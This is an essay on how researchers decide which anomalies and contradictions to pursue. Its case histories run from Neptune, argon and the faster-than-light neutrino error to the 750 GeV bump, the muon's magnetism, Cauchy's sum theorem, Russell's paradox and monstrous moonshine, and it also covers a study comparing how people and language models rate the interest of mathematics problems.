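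A laboratory gets too many unexpected results to pursue them all as possible discoveries. Checking the method first usually takes less work, and it helps identify the few results that deserve more time.

Dunbar also studied whether people benefit from pursuing an unexpected result. In a 1993 experiment, participants used a simulated laboratory to work out how some genes control others. They began with the idea that one gene switches another on, but the actual mechanism kept genes off until it was removed, so their results didn't fit. Some participants kept looking for evidence for their first idea and failed to find the mechanism. Others made it their goal to explain the unexpected results, and some of them found it. Participants chose their own goals, so better reasoners may have been more likely to try to explain the unexpected results. The anomaly also had an explanation that participants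 could find, which isn't guaranteed in a real laboratory.

### What makes a mathematics problem interesting?

People often have to judge a mathematics problem before they know its solution. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgements with those of 12 language models. The researchers asked 63 people recruited online to think about each of ten problems for at least a minute, then rate how interesting and difficult it was from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were altered versions of those. The researchers excluded six participants who rated "What is 28 + 13?" above 90 for interest.

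People's average ratings of how interesting the problems were agreed fairly well. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two groups, one group's averages accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the other's. The models' averages accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in the averages for all participants. A model can exceed 71 per cent because averages from all the participants are less noisy than averages from half of them. The set contained only 18 problems, and some were very easy, such as counting backwards from 100 in sevens. Agreement that these were dull may explain part of the result.

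The models were worse at reproducing the range of human opinion. Two groups of people differed by 9.5 points on a measure of how far one set of ratings would have to move to match the other. GPT-5's ratings differed from people's by 21.2 points, and those of the closest model, a small one from Mistral, differed by 12.4. A model that predicts average interest well may therefore be a poor substitute for a community whose members choose different problems. These models are more than a year old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

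Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 school students competing at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each rated four Olympiad problems and chose reasons from a list. The three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. A surprising result, new ideas, and a problem unlike any the contestant had seen before were also on the list but were chosen less often, and the list did not include contradiction.

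This preference for elegance resembles Poincaré's account of how mathematicians filter their ideas, but the contestants were judging competition problems. They knew that someone had chosen each problem because a strong student could solve it within hours. Research mathematicians have no such assurance, and a simple, elegant statement may take centuries to prove, as Fermat's last theorem did.

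## Case histories: anomalies in the natural sciences

When a measurement does not fit a successful theory, the cause may be faulty equipment, chance, something not yet discovered, a mistake in working out what the theory predicts, or the theory itself. Each has been the cause in at least one well-known case, and the size of the mismatch was usually a poor guide to which one was responsible.

### Uranus and Mercury

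William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers soon had trouble predicting its path. Alexis Bouvard, who published tables of its motion in 1821, could not reconcile observations made since the discovery with older ones by astronomers who had mistaken the planet for a star. He blamed the older observations and dropped them, but Uranus still drifted away from the positions in his tables. By the mid-1840s the error was about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon.

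To explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers considered drag from a thin gas, an unseen moon, a collision with a comet, and a change in the law of gravity at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England separately calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted. The accuracy was partly luck, since Le Verrier and Adams had both assumed too large an orbit, and their predictions would have been much worse for other dates.

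In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun moves round by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets accounted for all but 38 of them (43 by Simon Newcomb's 1882 calculation). Le Verrier first checked whether Venus might be heavier than astronomers thought, but the extra mass needed, about a tenth, would have noticeably disturbed the Earth's orbit. So he again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan.

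Observers reported Vulcan several more times, including during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm a sighting. Photographs of eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed nothing large enough to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In November 1915, Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity without adjusting anything to fit.

Le Verrier's second proposal was as reasonable as his first, which had succeeded, and the evidence available in 1859 could not have shown that the second would fail. The anomaly was genuine, but half a century of work on it contributed little to the theory that explained it. Einstein was mainly trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Mercury's orbit was most useful afterwards, as a test that the new theory passed and Newton's failed.

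### Heavy nitrogen and fast neutrinos

In 1892 the British physicist Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from air was denser than nitrogen made from ammonia. The difference was only about one part in a thousand, but some of the nitrogen in the ammonia method also came from air. When Rayleigh replaced that air with pure oxygen, the difference grew to about one part in 200. A glass globe held 2.310 grams of nitrogen from air, compared with 2.299 grams of nitrogen from chemical compounds.

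Rayleigh tested the ordinary explanations first. Traces of hydrogen might have made the chemical nitrogen too light, but adding hydrogen and then purifying the gas made no difference. Some of the nitrogen molecules might have split, but a sample kept for eight months had the same density as before. Several compounds all gave the lighter gas. Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay then isolated the cause, and in 1894 they announced a new element, argon, which makes up nearly 1 per cent of the air. Henry Cavendish had come close to finding it in 1785, when he removed the nitrogen and oxygen from a sample of air and reported that a small bubble of gas remained, but nobody followed up his report for a century.

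The neutrino anomaly of 2011 looked at least as strong. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sent neutrinos 730 kilometres through the Earth to OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner. The team had detected more than 15,000 neutrinos and calculated a statistical significance of six standard deviations, so chance was a very unlikely explanation.

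The team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses to time neutrinos individually, and got nearly the same answer. But both measurements used the same timing system. The researchers eventually found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, and a clock fault that partly cancelled the delay. Meanwhile, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported that seven neutrinos timed by a separate detector in the same laboratory arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with uncertainties of about 5 and 9 nanoseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), as later revised, concludes that the arrival time was compatible with the speed of light. With better timing equipment, the OPERA team narrowed the difference to 0.6 nanoseconds, give or take about 3, in *Measurement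 of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012).

Rayleigh had changed the source of the gas, whereas the OPERA team at first changed the beam but kept the suspect clock. Seven neutrinos timed at a different detector were therefore better evidence than thousands timed at the original one. The researchers in the laboratories Dunbar studied blamed the method before the theory, which would have been the correct response to the OPERA result but not to the nitrogen anomaly.

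### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, about 800 times the mass of a proton. A new particle that decayed into two photons would produce such an excess, but chance might also produce one.

A bump's local significance measures how unlikely chance alone would be to produce so large an excess at that particular mass. But the physicists would have been just as excited by a bump at 600 or 900 GeV, so they also use global significance, which measures how unlikely chance would be to produce an equally striking bump anywhere in the search. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) explains that the ATLAS team calculated it by simulating many experiments in which no new particle existed and finding the strongest bump in each.

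| Data | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 standard deviations (1 in 21,000) | 2.1 (1 in 56) |
| CMS, 2015 and earlier data combined | 3.4 (1 in 3,000) | 1.6 (1 in 18) |

The ATLAS figures come from *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016). The correction is about the same as if ATLAS had looked in 370 separate places, but it doesn't account for the many other searches that the collider's teams run. If 100 independent searches each had a 1 in 56 chance of producing such a bump, the chance of at least one would be about 84 per cent.

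At the time, there were reasonable arguments both for and against treating the 750 GeV excess as a sign of new physics. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) called it strong evidence because two experiments had found it at nearly the same mass. This was a fair point, since the ATLAS bump indicated where to look in the CMS data, so the CMS result needed less correction for searching across many masses. *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2016) questioned the curve that ATLAS had used to estimate how many photon pairs to expect without a new particle. Low-energy data had almost entirely determined the curve's shape, and the curve fitted poorly near the bump. With a more flexible curve, the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 standard deviations.

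Theorists wrote hundreds of papers on the bump. *The 750GeV diphoton excess* (2016) appeared within weeks of the announcement, and its reference list already had more than 150 entries. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports that a fresh analysis of the 2015 data reduced the local significance to 3.4 standard deviations. In 2016 ATLAS collected nearly four times as much data as in 2015, and the new data showed no noticeable excess. By August the bump was gone. It had been a statistical fluctuation of a size that, according to the global figures, was not very unlikely.

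### Why a 9 per cent chance may be enough

Suppose that one excess in 1,000 comes from a real effect, and that the data on a particular excess are 100 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is due to chance. The odds before seeing the data are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives 100 to 999, so the chance that the effect is real is 100 ÷ 1,099, or about 9 per cent. If one excess in ten were real, the same data would give a chance of about 92 per cent.

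The 750 GeV bump was probably no better than the 9 per cent case. By a common approximation, an excess of *z* standard deviations favours the best-fitting new particle by at most e^(*z*²/2) to 1, which is about 2,000 to 1 for the ATLAS figure of 3.9. Dividing by the 370 places where a bump could have appeared leaves about 5 to 1. CMS initially reported a local excess of 2.6 standard deviations near the same mass, which multiplies the odds by at most 29, to roughly 160 to 1. If one excess in 1,000 is a real effect, the chance of a new particle was then at most 14 per cent, and much lower if Davis and colleagues were right about the curve.

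Even a small chance of a discovery can justify a test. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer (2025) takes the comparison of gain, likelihood and cost that Peirce recommended for hypotheses and applies it to experiments. If a discovery would be worth 100 units and a test costs 2, a 9 per cent chance gives an expected net gain of 7 units. Fischer adds that one facility may answer several questions at once, which makes it more worthwhile than any one of them would alone. The collider was going to run in 2016 for many other reasons, so testing the bump cost very little extra.

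The same argument does not justify hundreds of theoretical papers. Most would be worth little unless the particle existed, and physicists would find out within months whether it did. A few early papers could help experimenters decide what else to look for, but the three-hundredth explanation added much less than the third and took about as long to write. An anomaly with a 9 per cent chance of being real may justify an inexpensive test but not much of a field's attention.

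### The muon's magnetism

The muon resembles the electron but is short-lived and about 207 times as heavy. It behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength, *g*, is slightly more than 2. Physicists study the excess, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, because every kind of particle contributes to it, including any not yet discovered.

An experiment completed at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2001 measured *a* to 0.54 parts per million. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (Gorringe, 2026), the result was 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, and later calculations widened the gap to more than 3. Physicists moved the storage ring to Fermilab, near Chicago, and measured again. Their first result, in 2021, agreed with Brookhaven's, and the two combined differed from the prediction by 4.2 standard deviations.

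*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) describes how the Fermilab team checked its measurement. The team divided the data by magnet current, magnetic field, time of day and other variables, and found no pattern. It also found three corrections to its earlier results, including one for a sign error, and settled them before looking at the last measurement. The final Fermilab value is accurate to 127 parts per billion.

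The prediction changed. Its most uncertain part comes from quarks and the strong force. For decades, physicists inferred this part from experiments in which electrons collide with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. They can now also calculate it directly by simulating the strong force on a grid of points, a method called lattice QCD.

| | *a*, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Distance from measurement |
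|---|---|---|
| Measured average, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | |
| Prediction from collision data, 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 5.8 standard deviations |
| Prediction from lattice QCD, 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.6 standard deviations |

If physicists had kept the 2020 prediction, the final measurement would have differed from it by more than five standard deviations, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. Statistical significance accounts only for uncertainties that researchers know about and estimate correctly.

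The lattice result could also have been wrong, particularly as the researchers knew what answer would agree with experiment. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group guarded against this in its 2024 calculation by multiplying the data by unknown random numbers and removing them only after finishing the analysis. Two other groups obtained similar results, with larger uncertainties. A newer calculation, which uses collision data only at low energies where the experiments agree, differs from the measured value by 0.5 standard deviations.

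The muon therefore no longer provides good evidence of unknown particles, but an anomaly remains. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) describes the clash between the new calculations and the collision experiments behind the old ones. Those experiments also disagree with each other. Several teams claim to have measured how often collisions produce pairs of pions to better than 1 per cent, yet their results differ by a few per cent at some energies. After a new measurement by the CMD-3 experiment in Russia, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) judged that the results could no longer be combined meaningfully. Zhang (2026), in *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via e⁺e⁻ measurements*, discusses a preliminary new analysis from the BaBar experiment that is largely independent of its 2009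 analysis, and expects results from four other experiments.

Physicists worked on this anomaly for twenty years without finding a new particle. But over the past decade the anomaly gave them a strong reason to improve lattice calculations, whose uncertainty fell from 5–10 per cent to under 1 per cent. It also led them to a disagreement between experiments that they might otherwise have missed.

### Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan

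Philosophers have disagreed about how much an anomaly should count against a theory, and so about how urgently scientists should respond to one. Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must forbid some observations, and that a reproducible effect it forbids refutes it. He allowed scientists to save the theory with an added assumption only if this made the theory easier to test. The assumption that Neptune existed met that standard, because anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet, and so did the assumption that Vulcan existed. Under Popper's rule, the failed searches for Vulcan then counted heavily against Newton's theory, but astronomers were surely right to keep using it while they had nothing better. OPERA also shows that an effect can be reproduced with the same equipment and still be wrong.

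Thomas Kuhn thought scientists were right to set most anomalies aside. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he pointed out that every theory has unexplained results and that anyone who examined them all would get little else done. He thought an anomaly became urgent if it threatened a theory's basic principles, blocked an important practical use or resisted experts' best efforts for long enough. These criteria fit Mercury well, and following them would have saved most of the effort spent on the 750 GeV bump. But they are a poor guide to the nitrogen anomaly, because a discrepancy of half a per cent in the density of a gas threatened no basic principle and blocked no practical use. Cavendish's contemporaries did set aside his unexplained bubble of gas.

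Imre Lakatos agreed in 1970 that theories have anomalies from the start, and wanted to judge how scientists respond to them over time. A research programme has a core that its supporters protect by changing other assumptions. The programme is progressing if those changes lead to predictions of new facts that observers then confirm, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. By this standard, the prediction of Neptune was a success for Newton's programme and the prediction of Vulcan was a failure. General relativity did better, because it also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed in 1919. But the predictions of Neptune and Vulcan looked much the same until somebody searched for the planets, so Lakatos's standard is better for reviewing a programme than for choosing what to study next.

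Larry Laudan proposed in 1977 that scientists should weigh anomalies instead of counting them. An anomaly matters more if the prediction is far off or the problem has long resisted solution, and most of all if a rival theory has solved it. Mercury's orbit was a nuisance for Newton's theory until general relativity explained it in 1915. It then became a serious objection, although the discrepancy was still 43 arcseconds per century. The 750 GeV bump was only months old and no established rival predicted it, so it deserved little weight. The muon discrepancy would have ranked highly by Laudan's standard because of its size and age, but that ranking would not have shown that the fault lay in the prediction.

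Laudan also separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. As Fischer explains, Laudan thought that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most, and the most important, problems, but that it is always rational to work on whichever approach is solving problems fastest. This is the most useful of the four accounts for someone deciding what to work on, though the rate of progress is hard to estimate when an anomaly is new.

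None of the four gives much weight to how easily others could check an anomaly, yet this mattered a great deal in practice. Galle needed one night, Rayleigh needed other sources of nitrogen, and checking the neutrino result required a second detector. Vulcan was much harder to rule out because astronomers could search properly only during the few minutes of a total eclipse.

### Novelty and testability in particle physics

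*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* argues that ease of testing has become one of the two main reasons particle physicists work on a model. The other is radical novelty, meaning a new kind of approach to a problem, not just a new prediction. Since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, the Large Hadron Collider has produced no confirmed particle beyond the Standard Model, and a more powerful machine is decades away. The elegant theories that physicists once preferred have mostly failed or become hard to test.

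In 2015, particles called B mesons seemed to decay into electrons more often than into muons, an anomaly because the rates should have been nearly equal. The discrepancy was 2.6 standard deviations, and by 2021 it had grown to about 3. Theorists proposed new particles to explain it, although many of their models needed delicate adjustment to avoid conflicts with other data. Then the experimenters found that they had mistaken some other particles for electrons, and the discrepancy disappeared.

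Another example is the idea that gravity repels antimatter. Hardly anyone expected this, but CERN was already producing antiprotons, so a test was fairly cheap. In 2023 physicists released antihydrogen atoms from a trap and counted how many left through the top and the bottom. Their results ruled out repulsion as strong as ordinary gravity.

The argument for testability is convincing because it follows from comparing costs and benefits. The case for novelty is weaker because it rests on the failure of older approaches, which is a reason to try something else but not evidence that any particular new idea will work. The relaxion, proposed in 2015 as a novel explanation for why the Higgs boson is so light, inspired many variants, each of which solved some problems and created others. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* acknowledges that some of these models solve problems at a rate of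 effectively zero, and treats this as a reason to look beyond Laudan's standard. Someone who accepts that standard could just as easily conclude that physicists should work on something else.

### Searching archives for anomalies

Telescopes have recorded far more images than astronomers can look at, so programs now search them for oddities. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used a neural network called AnomalyMatch to search small images from the Hubble Space Telescope archive. They started with three images of a rare object, a young star's dust disc seen from the side. The program ranked other images by how unusual they seemed, the researchers labelled some of the results, and the program trained again. The final training set had 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.

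Ranking the whole archive took about two and a half days. The researchers then examined the 5,000 highest-scoring images. Most were repeats because the catalogue often split one large object into several entries. Removing the repeats left 1,339 distinct objects. O'Ryan judged 163 of them ordinary, a false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent. The rest included 629 merging galaxies, 140 possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of others behind them) and 43 objects that O'Ryan could not classify. Of the 1,339 objects, 810 did not appear in the astronomical literature.

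This is a good yield, since the 1,176 anomalies that passed inspection amount to about one in 85,000 images. A program that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary images would have produced nearly a million false alarms, so the researchers looked only at the top of the ranking and can't say how many anomalies the program missed. The lenses remain candidates until someone models them or observes them again.

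The program was better at finding unusual images than important ones. Some of the false alarms were dense fields of stars, which did look unlike the rest of the archive but were of little interest to astronomers. Nearly half of the finds were merging galaxies, which are fairly common. The researchers found no new examples of the dusty discs they had set out to find, partly because the archive has few suitable images of them. Their labels improved the results by training the program to pick out the oddities they cared about, but probably also made it favour anomalies like those they already knew. A similar search of collider data would turn up more chance deviations like the 750 GeV bump, because the program would be looking for every kind of deviation.

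### Forgotten failures

Anomalies that led to discoveries, such as those of Neptune and argon, are in the textbooks, but few people outside physics remember the excess that ATLAS found near 2 TeV in its earlier data, among pairs of the particles that carry the weak force. Its global significance was 2.5 standard deviations, higher than that of the 750 GeV bump, yet other searches of similar sensitivity did not find it. Even the failures that people do remember are unusual. The neutrino result made headlines because it seemed to contradict Einstein, while most faulty cables take someone an afternoon to sort out and are never mentioned in the literature.

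Selective reporting by historians can make anomalies seem far more likely to lead to discoveries than they are. Suppose that scientists pursue 1,000 anomalies, 10 of which lead to discoveries, and that historians write about every success but only one failure in 50. The histories will then describe 10 successes and about 20 failures, and a reader will conclude that a third of anomalies lead to discoveries, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

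Case histories can leave out potential successes as well as failures. Cavendish's bubble is famous only because Rayleigh and Ramsay later explained it, and old notebooks may contain other discoveries that nobody has followed up. We can't tell from case histories how many. To calculate a success rate, we would need a list of anomalies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, with the failures left in. O'Ryan and Gómez published such a list for the top of their ranking, including the 163 ordinary objects, but nobody kept one for the nineteenth century.

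## Case histories: contradictions and coincidences in mathematics

Mathematicians can't attribute a contradiction to faulty equipment, but finding the mistaken step can take them decades. A coincidence may have no deeper reason, because numbers often agree by chance.

### A theorem with exceptions

In 1821 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem about infinite series of functions. It concerned series that converge, meaning that their running totals settle towards a definite sum. If every term is continuous, so that its graph has no jumps, then according to the theorem the sum is continuous too. Five years later the young Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem seemed to have exceptions, and gave this series:

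sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − ¼ sin 4*x* + …

Every term of the series is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps at *x* = π. Between −π and π the series adds up to *x*/2, so just below π the sum is close to 1.57. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum is zero, and just above π it is close to −1.57.

Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, traces the series to Joseph Fourier's work on heat and, before that, to a paper by Leonhard Euler. Anyone who knew the series could have seen the problem as soon as Cauchy's book appeared, but only if they thought of the series and the book together.

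Cauchy's proof splits the sum *s*(*x*) into the sum of the first *n* terms, *s*ₙ(*x*), and the remainder, *r*ₙ(*x*). If we move *x* by a small amount *α*, *s*ₙ(*x*) changes very little, because it is a finite sum of continuous functions. The remainders at *x* and at *x* + *α* are both tiny if *n* is large, because the series converges. So the whole sum changes very little.

The mistake is in the claim about remainders. As Sørensen explains, the *n* that makes them tiny depends on *α*, and it may grow without limit as *α* shrinks. Abel's series shows this close to π:

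| Distance of *x* below π | Terms added | Total so far | Full sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.938 | 1.521 | 0.583 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.945 | 1.566 | 0.621 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.946 | 1.570 | 0.624 |

At any one of these points, adding more terms eventually removes the shortfall. But however many terms we add, there is a point still closer to π where the total is short by about 0.62.

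### Uniform convergence

We can repair the proof by requiring the remainders to become small everywhere at once. A series converges in the ordinary sense if, for every point *x* and every permitted error *ε*, there is a number *N* such that the remainder at *x* is smaller than *ε* after any *n* > *N* terms. It converges uniformly if, for every *ε*, a single *N* works for every *x* in the interval. Cauchy's argument then works. We choose *n* so that every remainder is below *ε*/3, then choose *α* small enough that the sum of the first *n* terms changes by less than *ε*/3, so the whole sum changes by less than *ε*.

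Abel did not find this condition. He replaced Cauchy's theorem with a narrower one about series of the form *v*₀(*x*) + *v*₁(*x*)*α* + *v*₂(*x*)*α*² + …, but his proof had much the same gap. At each *x* he took the largest of an infinite list of quantities, and tacitly assumed that one bound would hold for all nearby values of *x*. Sørensen reports that two further attempts in Abel's notebooks have essentially the same problem. Abel knew that Cauchy's theorem failed, but this did not show him which step was wrong. Philipp Seidel in Germany and George Stokes in England separately identified the missing condition in the late 1840s.

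Imre Lakatos made this a model of how mathematics grows in his book *Proofs and Refutations*. In its appendix, *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (online edition 2015), he describes how mathematicians start with a conjecture and a rough proof that breaks it into smaller claims. When a counterexample appears, they re-examine the proof, find the "guilty lemma" that the counterexample violates, and add it to the theorem as a condition. This resembles the way a SAT solver learns a clause from a conflict, except that the lemma may be one that nobody had written down.

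Lakatos added that mathematicians often go on to look for the same lemma in other proofs. Uniform convergence, which came out of the contradiction that refuted the original theorem, proved most valuable in those other proofs. For example, it also justifies integrating a series one term at a time.

### What did Cauchy mean?

Historians disagree about whether Cauchy made the mistake. In 1853 he published a new version of the theorem and illustrated it with a series like Abel's, without mentioning Abel. In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017), Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues point out that the new version contains nothing like the modern definition with *N* and *ε*. Cauchy required the remainder to be "always" infinitely small when *n* is infinitely large, and he tested this at *x* = 1/*n*, where the remainder stays near 0.62. Bascelli and colleagues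 argue that "always" covered infinitely small values of *x* as well as ordinary ones.

It is unclear whether Cauchy added a condition in 1853 or explained one he had always intended. If he had always intended it, Abel's series was a counterexample only to his readers' interpretation of the theorem. Lakatos came to favour a reading of this kind, and nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* describes his argument that the dispute rests on different conceptions of the continuum, the number line.

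Sørensen also thinks Abel had a reason for writing "exception" instead of "counterexample." Mathematicians at the time often treated a theorem as a general rule that might fail in particular cases, so Abel's readers may not have felt much pressure to find a faulty step. Christoph Gudermann had already described a form of uniform convergence in 1838 while working on elliptic functions, and his student Karl Weierstrass was using the idea by 1841. The contradiction led Seidel to uniform convergence, but mathematicians would probably have had the concept without it.

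### Russell's paradox

The best-known contradiction in mathematics concerns sets. The German logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic, using a system that in effect provided a set for every condition, containing exactly the things that meet it. Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of all cats, for example, is not a cat. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves:

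*R* = {*x* : *x* ∉ *x*}

If *R* is a member of itself, it must meet the condition, so it is not a member of itself. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself. Russell wrote to Frege in 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was already at the printer.

One might hope to avoid *R* and keep the rest of the system, but classical logic does not allow this. From a contradiction it can prove any statement at all:

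1. *R* is a member of itself.
2. Therefore, either *R* is a member of itself or 2 + 2 = 5.
3. *R* is not a member of itself.
4. Therefore, 2 + 2 = 5.

Each step is valid. Once a system contains a contradiction, having a proof in it is no longer evidence that a statement is true.

Russell avoided the contradiction by sorting objects into types. Individuals have the lowest type, sets of individuals the next, sets of those sets the next, and so on. A set can contain only things of the type immediately below its own. "*x* is a member of *x*" is then ungrammatical, so nobody can define *R*, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. A drawback is a good deal of repetition, since each sufficiently high type has its own version of the number 2. Russell also needed extra axioms that many critics did not accept as logic.

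Ernst Zermelo published a different repair in 1908. He let a set have members of different kinds, but a condition could only pick out members of an existing set. Given a set *A*, we can still form the set of all members of *A* that are not members of themselves. If this new set belonged to *A*, Russell's argument would produce a contradiction, so it does not belong to *A*. Every set therefore leaves something out. The argument that produced a contradiction in Frege's system thus proves in Zermelo's that there is no set of all sets.

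Most mathematicians now work with an extended version of Zermelo's axioms, while types are widely used in programming languages and in proof checkers such as Lean. Because both repairs block the paradox, mathematicians had to choose between them by what each let them prove and how convenient it was.

### A contradiction that did little harm

Some contradictions can wait. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed the calculus in the late seventeenth century using infinitely small quantities, or infinitesimals. To find how fast *x*² grows, we increase *x* by an infinitesimal *o*, and divide the change in *x*² by *o*:

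[(*x* + *o*)² − *x*²] / *o* = 2*x* + *o*

We then discard the leftover *o*, and the answer is 2*x*. The philosopher George Berkeley objected in 1734 that *o* can't be zero, because we divided by it, and can't be anything else, because we threw it away without changing the answer. He did not deny that the answers were right.

Colin Maclaurin replied in 1742 with a long treatise that proved results in the style of ancient Greek geometry. Its proofs were careful but laborious, and most mathematicians went on using the quicker methods. Over the next century they applied the calculus to planets, vibrating strings and the flow of heat. Le Verrier and Adams used it to calculate Neptune's position before Weierstrass and others had put the calculus on its modern foundation, which uses limits instead of infinitesimals.

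Infinitesimals turned out to be sound. Bascelli and colleagues quote the mathematician Felix Klein, who wrote in 1908 that a proper theory of them was not impossible but that nobody had made any progress. In the early 1960s Abraham Robinson constructed a consistent number system that includes them. In it, *o* is never zero, and the last step of the calculation rounds 2*x* + *o* to the nearest ordinary number. Some historians argue that Leibniz had reasoned in roughly this way, treating quantities as equal if they differed by a negligible amount. If so, Berkeley had found a badly explained rule rather than a contradiction.

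### When to shelve a contradiction

Philosophers have tried to explain how people can reason safely from inconsistent assumptions. One approach, paraconsistent logic, changes the rules so that a contradiction no longer implies every statement. In 2004 Bryson Brown and Graham Priest proposed a method called "chunk and permeate", which puts incompatible assumptions in separate chunks. In the calculation above, the first chunk assumes that *o* is not zero and derives 2*x* + *o*. Only that result passes to the second chunk, which assumes that *o* is zero and derives 2*x*. Restricting what passes between the chunks keeps each one consistent.

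John Norton makes a related point about physics. In an infinite universe evenly filled with matter, Newton's theory of gravity can give any force at all on an object, depending on the order in which we add up the pulls. Physicists did not conclude that the theory was useless. Norton thinks they decided which conclusions to trust by relying on their knowledge of the subject more than on any general rule of logic.

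These accounts suggest that a contradiction can reasonably wait if people know which steps lead to it and have another way to check their results. Eighteenth-century mathematicians met both conditions fairly well. They could compare a calculated orbit with the sky, or a calculated area with one they already knew. Frege could not set his contradiction aside, because the whole purpose of his system was to certify arithmetic, and a proof gives no assurance in a system where every statement can be proved. Most working mathematicians in 1902 were not trying to certify arithmetic, so a number theorist could reasonably leave Russell's paradox to the logicians.

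The balance can change as a subject develops. Experts disagreed about which steps were safe in working with series like Abel's, and they often had no independent check. Clarifying the foundations therefore became immediately useful. In Peirce's terms, the expected benefit had risen, and the work had probably become easier too, because Cauchy and others had supplied better definitions.

### Monstrous moonshine

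In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that

196,884 = 196,883 + 1

The number on the left comes from the *j*-function, which number theorists had studied since the nineteenth century. We can write it as a series with whole-number coefficients:

*j* = 1/*q* + 744 + 196,884*q* + 21,493,760*q*² + 864,299,970*q*³ + …

The number on the right comes from the Monster, a collection of about 8 × 10^53 symmetries that mathematicians had predicted but not yet constructed. Apart from the trivial case in which nothing moves, the smallest space in which these symmetries can act has 196,883 dimensions. John Conway called the idea of a connection "moonshine", meaning nonsense, according to *John Keith Stuart McKay* (2023), a memorial article.

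*A short introduction to Monstrous Moonshine* (2019) reports that most people at first thought the equation might be a mere coincidence. That was a fair response to a single equation. Two random six-digit numbers agree to within 1 only about once in 300,000 tries, but comparing a thousand notable numbers from one field with a thousand from another makes a million comparisons, so we should expect about three such matches by luck.

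McKay wrote to John Thompson, an expert on groups of symmetries, who looked at the next coefficients. The next two spaces on the Monster's list have 21,296,876 and 842,609,326 dimensions, and Thompson found that

21,493,760 = 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876

864,299,970 = 2 × 1 + 2 × 196,883 + 21,296,876 + 842,609,326

Any whole number is a sum of this kind if we may use as many 1s as we like, so Thompson's match is significant only because it needed so few terms. If we may use each of the numbers 1, 196,883 and 21,296,876 at most twice, only 17 of the first 21.7 million whole numbers are possible totals, so a random number in that range would fit about once in a million tries. Thompson also had not searched through many functions to find a match, because McKay's equation had already indicated which function and which group to compare.

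Each dimension is one entry in a large table of numbers that describes the Monster. As a next test, Thompson suggested replacing the dimensions with other entries from the table to produce new series. Conway looked in a roughly 150-year-old book by Carl Jacobi and found that the first terms of these series matched special functions that number theorists already knew. *Monstrous moonshine and the classification of CFT* quotes Conway as calling this "one of the most exciting moments in my life".

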